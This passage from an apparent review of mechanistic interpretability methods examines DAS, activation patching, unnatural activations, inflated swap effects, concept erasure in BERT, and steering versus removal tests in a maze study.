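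Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that the activations produced by real inputs usually occupy a small part of the available space, and that this part can extend into the unread dimensions. A faithful direction can therefore have a large unread component. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLP layers, but see no reason to consider it an error.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because both sides accept every number in the three-neuron example. When x rises from 1 to 5, the change along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4 to the output, the change along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and the change in h3 adds 4. Wu and colleagues say such a network computes x − x + x, copying x in two ways and cancelling one of them. Makelov and colleagues prefer to say that h1 and h2 take no part in the computation. They acknowledge that in rotated coordinates for the hidden layer, the mixed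 direction takes over the role of h3.

The definition of the natural indirect effect attributes the full effect to the mixed direction, because the swap changes that direction while holding (1, −1, 0)/√2 at its base value, even though the two always change together on real inputs. To deny that the mixed direction is a mediator, a researcher has to assume that neurons or whole layers are the right units. Makelov and colleagues defend that assumption for transformers by arguing that heads and MLP layers visibly perform different functions. They also think it unlikely that strong effects cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer along a route, particularly when random weights give the same result.

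Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Wu and colleagues argue that the MLP direction barely works, since it changed only 4.2 percent of predictions. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the prediction. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. In their replication, DAS changed the prediction as intended about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They consider the MLP result a failure to find anything there.

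But that example is far from GPT-2's behavior. At the model's average logit difference of about 3.5, a 46.7 percent reduction lowers the odds of the correct name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components usually share a signal, so one component need not change the prediction on its own. Both groups conclude that this MLP is not where the model represents name order. A researcher could have been misled by measuring logit differences, but would have reached that conclusion immediately by counting changed predictions.

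The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only have learned to return the source prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment shows that an MLP can contain a direction that changes one answer, but not that DAS would find a misleading direction when trained and tested properly.

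*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines how often successful swaps depend on abnormal pathways. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off showed which edits had relied on them. When the planted pathways could push later neurons outside their usual range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of successful DAS edits on a task about "he" and "she". These edits changed the model's choice between the two answers, so the objection about logit differences doesn't apply. All the edits were made to the residual stream, so editing there doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids abnormal pathways.

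But Liu and Chen had built the pathways to be strong. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on later neurons leaving their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement showed this dependence when they barred DAS from the main directions for grammatical number and applied it at the final token. The low figures don't rule out pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, because the method can miss them.

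### Why swaps produce unnatural activations

Edits often put a model into states that no input produces, and misleading directions are one case of this problem. Grant and colleagues proved that such states are nearly unavoidable when researchers swap individual coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the center.

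In general, swapping coordinates between activations in a set always gives another activation in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. This is because a series of swaps, each copying in one coordinate, can build any such combination. A convex set, meaning one without holes or dents, contains every combination only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the values that one coordinate can take depend on the value of another, as in the disc, some combinations are missing, and some swap will produce one of them. The theorem doesn't imply that every swap leaves the set, or that a typical swap goes far outside it.

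Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations for three common methods. They added average differences between conditions to activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replaced activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and used Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap, in a 7-billion-parameter model. They mainly measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference doesn't invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

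In the three-neuron network, swapping h3 from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this activation, since h1 and h3 are always equal in normal runs, but the mismatch makes no difference because no later part of the network uses h1. The swap along the mixed direction also gives an impossible activation, (3, 2, 1), but there the output changes only because h2 is 2 instead of its normal value of 0.

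### When a divergence is harmful

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h changes nothing after W. An edit that gives a value an unusual size can also be harmless if it preserves the value's sign and later layers use only the sign.

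A divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher's claim is about the normal one. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5
- unit 2: h2 − 0.5
- unit 3: h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network assigns an input to class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Inputs in class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 outputs zero for all four. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher might add this vector to class B activations to test whether it represents the class.

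| Class B activation | After the edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds in both rows. In the top row it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In the bottom row it works through unit 1, which the network uses for some class A inputs. Researchers who looked only at the output could not tell these cases apart.

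Grant and colleagues propose moving an edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This moves the top row to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where unit 3 is inactive and the network no longer chooses A. They take this as confirmation that the divergence had caused the edit's success. But the correction moves the bottom row to the same point, so that edit also stops working, even though it had worked through a normal unit. An average of natural activations may not itself be natural, so the correction can reject valid evidence as well as invalid evidence.

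Whether the top row is a problem depends on the claim. The hidden route doesn't matter if a developer claims only that adding the vector makes the network choose A, but the result doesn't support a researcher's claim that the network normally uses this direction to recognize class A. Even a change that doesn't affect a weight matrix's output could mislead someone studying how individual neurons contribute to that output, because the neurons' contributions change in ways that cancel out. And a researcher who wants to confirm that the network doesn't use a direction has to edit that direction. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can list the harmless divergences without first specifying the claim.

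A hidden route can also undermine a claim about control if the tests cover too few contexts. If we add a third class, C, to the example, the edited activation in the top row gives A when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. The unedited network would not give C until the signal passed 1. A developer who tested only signals below 0.75 would consider the edit safe.

### Measuring and reducing divergence

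Showing that no prompt can produce an edited activation establishes very little. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces such activations, even when the steering vector is an average difference between real activations. But a model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so it has only finitely many natural activations at each layer. Almost any continuous adjustment, even one too small to affect anything, will miss all of them.

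Distance from natural activations is more informative in principle, but it can't identify the pathway an edit worked through. Liu and Chen tested whether the distance to the nearest natural activation could pick out which successful edits had worked through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across settings in the "he" and "she" task, and at most 0.62 in the other task. In the pronoun task, edits that used the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. Checking whether later neurons left their usual range worked much better, except when the planted pathway kept every neuron within that range.

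Measuring how far a patch moves an activation can still help rule out general disruption if researchers pair the measurement with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the unedited ones, and lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. Patching at one token position restored 24.3 percent of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position, which moved the activation about as far, restored none. General damage from unnatural activations would probably have affected both positions. The comparison is weaker evidence against a dormant pathway that only the effective position can reach.

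Grant and colleagues tried to prevent divergence during training. Their method adds a penalty to the DAS objective:

total loss = DAS loss + ε·[½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)]

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and h* is the average of natural activations in which every variable has the value the edit was meant to produce. For an edit that makes a subject plural and leaves the tense alone, h* would be the average over real sentences with plural subjects in that tense. The coefficient ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

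A modified version of the penalty acts only on the dimensions that carry the variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes, using it alone in place of the usual DAS objective. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The new directions also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on these classes. But at the fitted slope, a reduction from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise that accuracy by less than one percentage point.

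The penalty needs labels for every variable in the hypothesis, and it reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike. Grant and colleagues say it lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. Their penalty didn't work when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal; DAS still produced false successes because it had no genuine pathway to find.

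## Learned subspaces that change the output more than the whole state

Penalties for unnatural activity don't change the main part of the DAS objective, so training still favors whatever makes the predicted output more likely. This can affect the size of the measured effect as well as the path through the model that produces it. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on name order, swapping one learned direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream changed the output more than swapping the whole residual stream, which contains that direction.

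Other published results follow the same pattern. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a DAS direction for movie-review sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. They scored each swap by how much of the logit difference between positive and negative reviews it transferred, with a full replacement set at 100 percent. The DAS direction scored 109.8 percent and a probe's direction 71.1 percent. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the entire activation, and Arora and colleagues concluded that it "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". These scores cannot be measures of how much of the model's normal computation passes through a subspace, because a subspace cannot carry more of that computation than the whole activation does.

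### Copying the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of every learned swap with G, the effect of swapping the entire activation at the same place. The full swap is ordinary activation patching and has no trained parameters, so no training objective can influence G. G is the indirect effect of the input through that place (the PIE, if the source prompt is the clean one). They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds G.

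G must equal the total effect, T, at some places. One is a complete layer, if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. Everything after the layer then depends only on its activations at all positions, plus weights and position information that are the same in both runs, so copying those activations reproduces the rest of the source run, including its output. Another is the last layer's output at the final position, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such places complete cuts. A swap whose effect exceeds T at a complete cut moves the output further than the source prompt does.

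Most published experiments patch one position in one layer. This is a partial cut, because the output also depends on positions that keep their base values. In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", both the adjective and the verb convey the sentiment. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the state at either word alone at layer 2 moves the output about half as far as T. The reference at a partial cut is therefore G, which researchers have to measure.

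### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. Let w be the gradient of the output measure, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each coordinate. To first order, meaning without the effects of curvature, moving the activation by v changes the output by w·v. Copying the whole state moves it by Δ, so G = w·Δ. Swapping only the component along a unit direction d moves it by (d·Δ)d, which gives

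effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ, the components of Δ add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ

One direction can exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The input changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1), so copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the input moves the activation, also gives 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.924, 0.383), gives 1.207. This swap moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), which includes a shift of 0.354 in a coordinate that the input never changes. The perpendicular direction accounts for the remaining (0.146, −0.354), and its effect of −0.207 is negative only because it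 undoes that shift. The larger score therefore does not mean that the best direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that the input changes, so copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the input's change and the gradient, moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of one half, which is again the dormant-pathway illusion.

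For one prompt pair, the largest effect of any direction is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), where ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. If θ is the angle between w and Δ and is less than 90 degrees, this is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. The factor is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. It is 1 only when the gradient and the change in the activation point the same way.

Let M be the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over many pairs. The mean effect of d is dᵀMd, which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The network and the prompts determine this range, so researchers can compute it before training anything. The mean effect of copying the whole state is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

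### What the objective rewards

Arora and colleagues trained DAS with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the source prompt's answer after the swap. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss. This loss keeps falling until the answer has a probability of 1. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after the plural prompt, a swap that raises the probability to 0.9 has a lower loss than one that reproduces the 0.6. Tigges and colleagues trained on the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

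Other objectives have a target. The squared error (e − T)², where e is the effect of the swap and T is the natural effect, is lowest when the two are equal. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* argues that strong objectives borrowed from fine-tuning make steering methods prone to overfitting. Its version of DAS instead matches the source run's whole next-token distribution. Probes and differences of averages don't use the effect of a swap.

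Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts such as a city's language, and indirect object identification. For each task and model, they trained one direction from the same three random starting points under each objective. They excluded task-model combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

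At the last state before the output, where G is exactly T, training with cross-entropy gave an effect above T in 1,103 of these cases. The median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. When training instead minimized the squared error between the effect and T, the median distance from T was 3 percent. Training to match the source distribution gave median effects between 0.91T and 1.06T, though single cases ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T. All three objectives used the same starting directions and training pairs, so the differences come from the objective.

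The formula also predicts the largest possible effect from the angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum of about 3.3T. The angle measured on training pairs predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent, depending on the model, excluding Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits and fits the first-order theory less well. Relative to T, the effect of cross-entropy DAS also grew with model size, by 16 to 29 percent from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

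G may be too low because the source activation also contains something that opposes the variable of interest. CausalGym's agreement pairs can change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and the new noun might favor the other verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.

Tigges and colleagues' direction reversed the model's preference on 53.5 percent of real review pairs, compared with at most 17.4 percent for the directions from other methods. But testing on new inputs isn't a safeguard by itself, because it only exposes effects specific to the training examples. A direction that pushes the model toward the answer on every input still passes this test. On the name task, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T on sentence templates absent from training in all 13 models with usable data.

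The exceptions mostly fit the theory. With twenty names, the task has more than 40 pairs of answers, and no single direction works for all of them. With one direction, the largest effect was below T in every model, but DAS exceeded T once it could use 16 or more dimensions. In another group of tasks, the base prompt's answer was "ever", which already had a very low probability in the models. Lowering that probability further barely reduces the cross-entropy loss, so DAS fell well short of the possible effect and sometimes stayed below T.

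### Inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the comparison in the six smallest models at 18,221 locations, where a location is one part of a sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14T.

To make the reference harder to exceed, they also copied the whole state together with that of one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and measured how much the location under test added to the effect. They define a location's effect in the best context, G*, as the larger of this added effect and the effect of copying the location alone. Cross-entropy DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though G* was not significantly above zero. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but a tenth were above 0.43T. A researcher who mapped where DAS succeeds would mark all 4,300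 locations as carrying the variable.

Much of the excess depends on attention. Suppose a head at the final position gives a word 1 percent of its attention. Because of the softmax, the word's score must rise by about 4.6 for its share to reach half. If the head doesn't read the part of the activation that the input changes, copying the whole state doesn't change this score, to first order. A learned direction can combine the changing part with a part that the head does read, as it combines Δ with w in the two-dimensional example. The head then copies far more from the word than it would in either unedited run.

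Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by freezing the attention weights after the edit at their values from the base run. This removed 58 percent of DAS's excess over G, summed over all locations, while the whole-state swaps kept 90 percent of their effect. At the last state before the output, there is no later attention to affect, so the excess there comes only from the geometry.

The target of the objective also matters inside the network. Squared error with T as the target gave effects a median of 0.09T above G, nearly as inflated as those from cross-entropy, because a single location usually carries only part of T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each location's own G as the target, the learned effects ended up close to G. The untrained difference of averages also had effects close to G, though they left the name task out of this comparison because its classes don't determine the answer. Another untrained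 direction, halfway between that difference and the average gradient, had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state in total. Inflation therefore depends on which direction a method picks, and an objective that rewards larger effects tends to pick an inflated one. Likewise, when the loss targets G, a learned effect that matches G is not evidence that the direction is correct.

### The CausalGym ranking

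CausalGym scores a method by how much its swaps shift the log odds toward the source prompt's answer. In Pythia-1b, DAS averaged 10.74 over the 29 tasks, compared with 3.66 for a probe and 3.17 for the difference of averages.

Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS's flexibility explained part of this lead. They built control tasks that keep the two classes of prompt but replace the answers with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control. In Pythia-1b, selectivity was 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. They attributed much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training, and noted that DAS finds effects even in a model with random weights.

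Selectivity describes a whole task, whereas swapping the whole state gives a reference score at each location. CausalGym had published scores for whole-state swaps, and Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the other methods' scores by these. DAS scored higher than the whole-state swap in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the six other methods together did so in only 112 of 1,740.

They also found an error in the benchmark's released code, which exchanges the token positions of the base and source prompts. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks, including the "author near the senators" task, so Arora and colleagues' published scores for that task may be somewhat inaccurate. In five Pythia models, correcting the order raised the difference of averages on these tasks from between 0.58 and 0.78 of the whole-state score to at least 0.96. The probes rose to about the same level. Retrained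 DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole-state swap. With the correction, the difference of averages and the probes recover nearly all of the natural effect, and most of DAS's lead over them comes from exceeding that effect.

The evidence better supported the published account of how information moves. One task uses prompts such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can be followed by "any". If the sentence starts with "The" instead, it calls for "some". Arora and colleagues described the negation moving from "No" to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. In Pythia-1b, whole-state swaps had their largest effects at the same words in the same order. But DAS still produced effects of 1.1T to 1.4T at the first word in layers where copying the whole state gave at most 0.06T. Freezing attention removed at least 97 percent of the DAS effect.

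Tigges and colleagues' 109.8 percent may not be a real excess over 100 percent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85.0 to 137.4 that accounts for choosing the best layer.

### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following for any learned swap with effect e:

1. Measure G*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same place in its best context, with an interval for its uncertainty. At a complete cut, use T.
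2. Report e/G*. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If e is above zero but G* is not, don't treat e as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend measuring e with attention frozen in every case. At one location, all this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Choosing the best context takes some further runs on the training pairs. For the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results in multiples of T were:

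| Location | DAS effect, e | Whole-state effect, G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By the DAS effect alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at layer 8. The whole-state effects reverse that order.

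In Pythia-410m, copying the whole state at the adjective and verb positions of a sentiment prompt moved the output by up to 121.7 percent of T. The patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and such a mixture can have a larger effect than the source prompt, so an effect above T at a partial cut isn't necessarily inflated. G* can be too low because it adds at most one other part of the sentence. If the network needs three parts together, as in an AND gate with three inputs, G* can be zero at each of them.

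A ratio near 1 also doesn't guarantee that a direction acts through the right route, because the ratio measures only the size of the effect. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so the ratio is 1. Conversely, a direction can be right even when its effect is inflated. In the name-order experiment, the learned residual direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state, but it agreed well with the known circuit.

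Some hypotheses also predict an output that neither prompt produces, so swapping the whole state gives no natural effect for comparison. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Suppose the base prompt is 27 + 64, which requires carrying a one, and the source prompt is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Swapping only the carry should change the base prompt's answer from 91 to 81, but copying the whole state favors the source prompt's answer, 29.

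They trained a slightly more flexible version of DAS, which rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two of its coordinates. Its swaps often produced the predicted sums. But moving activations around this two-dimensional space showed that one diagonal separated prompts with a carry from those without, while the other determined whether the answer shifted by ten. The method had paired a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, although other components could have compensated.

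## Comparing the effects of adding and removing a direction

In the carry experiment, swaps in the two learned dimensions often worked, yet removing both barely affected the model's arithmetic. These results are compatible because pushing an activation along a direction tests whether changes there can affect the behavior, while removing the direction tests whether the behavior depends on the values the model itself produces there.

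### Susceptibility and dependence

Removing a direction d overwrites the value along it with a constant c, usually zero or an average:

h − (d·h − c)d

The value along d then no longer varies with the prompt, so it can't carry information about the prompt to later layers. To measure how much of an input's effect this blocks, a researcher makes the same edit in a clean run and a corrupted run and checks how far the difference between their outputs shrinks. If Y_c is the output with the value fixed at c, the reduction is

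[Y(a) − Y(a′)] − [Y_c(a) − Y_c(a′)]

When c is the value from the corrupted run, the edit leaves that run unchanged and the reduction equals the NIE. When c is the value from the clean run, the reduction equals the PIE. With any other constant, the reduction may equal neither, unless the direction and the rest of the model don't interact.

Looking at only one run can make a neuron seem to mediate the effect of the input when it doesn't. Suppose neuron h2 in the three-neuron network were 1 for every input instead of 0. The output, 2·h2 + h3, would be 3 for x = 1 and 7 for x = 5. Setting h2 to zero would lower both outputs by 2, so the output depends on h2. But the difference between the outputs would still be 4, because none of the effect of x passes through h2.

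"Sufficiency" is too strong a term for what adding a direction tests, and "necessity" is too strong for what removing it tests, though researchers often use both. Barez and colleagues, for instance, describe activation patching as a check on whether the information a probe identifies is sufficient for the behavior. A sufficient condition guarantees the behavior wherever it holds, but a steering result covers only certain prompts and strengths, and the model may never produce the added value itself. A necessary condition is one the behavior can't occur without. Either input to an OR gate can produce the output alone, so neither is necessary when both are active. In an AND gate, each input is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

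### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing information that a probe can detect to test whether the model uses it. They studied BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole sentence at once and predicts individual words. To erase a grammatical property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear probe for the property and projects the probe's directions out of the activations. It then repeats both steps on what remains, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

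BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly when they were unmasked. After INLP erased coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb, determiner and so on) from the last layer, accuracy fell to 62 percent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 90 percent. Probes could also detect where phrases begin and end, with 85 and 83 percent accuracy respectively, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal.

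However, INLP can remove far more than the target property. To erase dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical role, it removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, its accuracy was 4.67 percent whether they erased dependency labels or removed random directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that change the activations less. For each class, mean projection removes the direction given by the average activation of that class minus the average of the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, in percent.

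| What the researchers removed | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

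With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more damage. How much BERT appears to depend on a property still varies with the method. Erasing dependency labels reduced performance by 15 points with mean projection and by 7 with LEACE, although probes for the labels scored 14.33 percent after either method.

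To check for collateral damage, Elazar and colleagues also proposed attaching the correct labels to the edited activations and retraining the output layer. In the repeat study, this brought accuracy back to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent after INLP had erased dependency labels. A recovery shows that the labels can make up for the damage, but as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the edit removed nothing else.

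Erasure can also remove too little. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, because those layers could recover the property from information a linear probe had missed. Shrinking a representation may erase nothing. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests a filter that scales some coordinates down without deleting them, and newly trained probes predicted the target properties with an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter. A null result after incomplete erasure doesn't rule out that the model uses the property.

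*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that stronger edits generally remove more of the target property but also disturb other properties more. The amount of disturbance depends partly on how separately the model represents the target and the other properties. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a method that erases even information that only nonlinear classifiers can read. When given the main task's labels, the method did this on representations from a DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy on that task.

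### Steering and removal in a maze

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a direction computed as the average activation after good outcomes minus the average after bad ones. Earlier work had proposed that a similar direction tracks a model's functional welfare. The main model, Qwen3-4B, made fifteen moves through an 11-by-11 maze described in text. One kind of tile added 15 points and another subtracted 15, and in every run an unavoidable wind carried the model onto one of them. Some runs included the announcement "In 3 steps a strong wind will carry you to", followed by the name of a tile. Each was paired with a run that had the same maze, wind and random draws but no announcement, so the two differed only in what the model was told in advance.

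For the steering test, Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement normally shifts the activation along the direction, then added that shift in runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8 percent of moves (95 percent interval 2.4 to 5.4). Shifts of the same size along eight random directions each changed at most 1 percent, so the model is more sensitive to this direction than to the random ones. But a real bad announcement changed about 41 percent of moves, so the normal shift along this one direction accounts for little of the announcement's effect. Adding six times the normal shift changed about half of all moves, so a test that used only the larger shift would make the direction look far more important than it normally is.

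The removal test compared runs with good and bad announcements. The model chose different moves in 0.313 of cases. Removing the direction at layer 24 lowered this only to 0.303, and removing a random direction gave 0.314. Removing the layer 24 direction did change 8.2 percent of individual moves. As in the example where h2 is always 1, the model's choices depended partly on the direction, but little of the announcement's effect passed through it.

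The constant matters more in Gemma-3-4B, where the value along the direction is large whatever the announcement. Removing this value changed roughly half of all moves. Replacing it with the average from runs without an announcement lowered the difference between good and bad announcements from about 0.51 to 0.45. Removing a random direction left the difference near 0.51.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores, and repeated the tests.

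| Measurement in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves changed by adding the natural shift | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Moves changed by adding a random direction | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Moves that differ between good and bad announcements | 31.3% | 19.2% |
| Share of the announcement's effect lost after removal at one layer | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Share lost after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

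Training raised dependence but lowered susceptibility, so steering alone would have suggested that the direction had become less important. In the three-layer test, dependence rose from 1.8 to 19.3 percent, partly because its denominator shrank. The denominator is the distance between the model's move probabilities after good and bad announcements, which fell from 0.239 to 0.113 with training. The absolute reduction in this distance from removing the direction still rose about fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. After training, removing the direction had a larger effect than matched random removals, but this result comes from a single training run.

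The low figures before training apply only to the places Li and colleagues edited. They removed the direction at the token where the model chooses its move, in one or three layers. The announcement was still in the text, so later attention heads could copy the information from it again. The model may also use the direction at other tokens or layers.

### Whether the direction tracks the outcome or its history

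A direction that measures how good an outcome is should give the same reading however the model receives that information. To test this, Li and colleagues added a receipt after the wind that stated the score change, either as a number or as a sentence. They fitted the direction on one kind of run and measured how well it separated good outcomes from bad ones in another. They report the probability that a run with a good outcome has a higher value along the direction than a run with a bad one, so 0.5 is chance level.

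The wording of the receipt made little difference. A direction fitted on numeric receipts kept at least 87 percent of its above-chance performance on verbal ones in every model, although transfer from verbal to numeric receipts was weaker in some. The announcement mattered much more, since a direction fitted on announced runs kept only 24 to 55 percent of its above-chance performance on unannounced runs with the same numeric receipt. In Qwen3-4B, the direction's score fell from 0.830 to 0.580, even though the model could output the correct score change in both cases.

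Li and colleagues also replayed recorded runs with one sentence changed. Swapping the good and bad announcements slightly reversed the average separation after the event, whereas swapping the reports of where the wind had taken the model reduced it by 18 percent. This is weaker evidence about history than the receipt test, because the announcement also carried most of the information about the outcome. It named the tile, while the landing report gave only a coordinate.

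Reinforcement learning raised the direction's share of the explained variation in remaining reward from 3 to 38 percent. But the direction still kept only 40 percent of its performance when moved from announced to unannounced runs. Li and colleagues conclude that it carries information about value but isn't a measure of the outcome alone. Their results are compatible with theories on which expectation is part of how good an outcome is.

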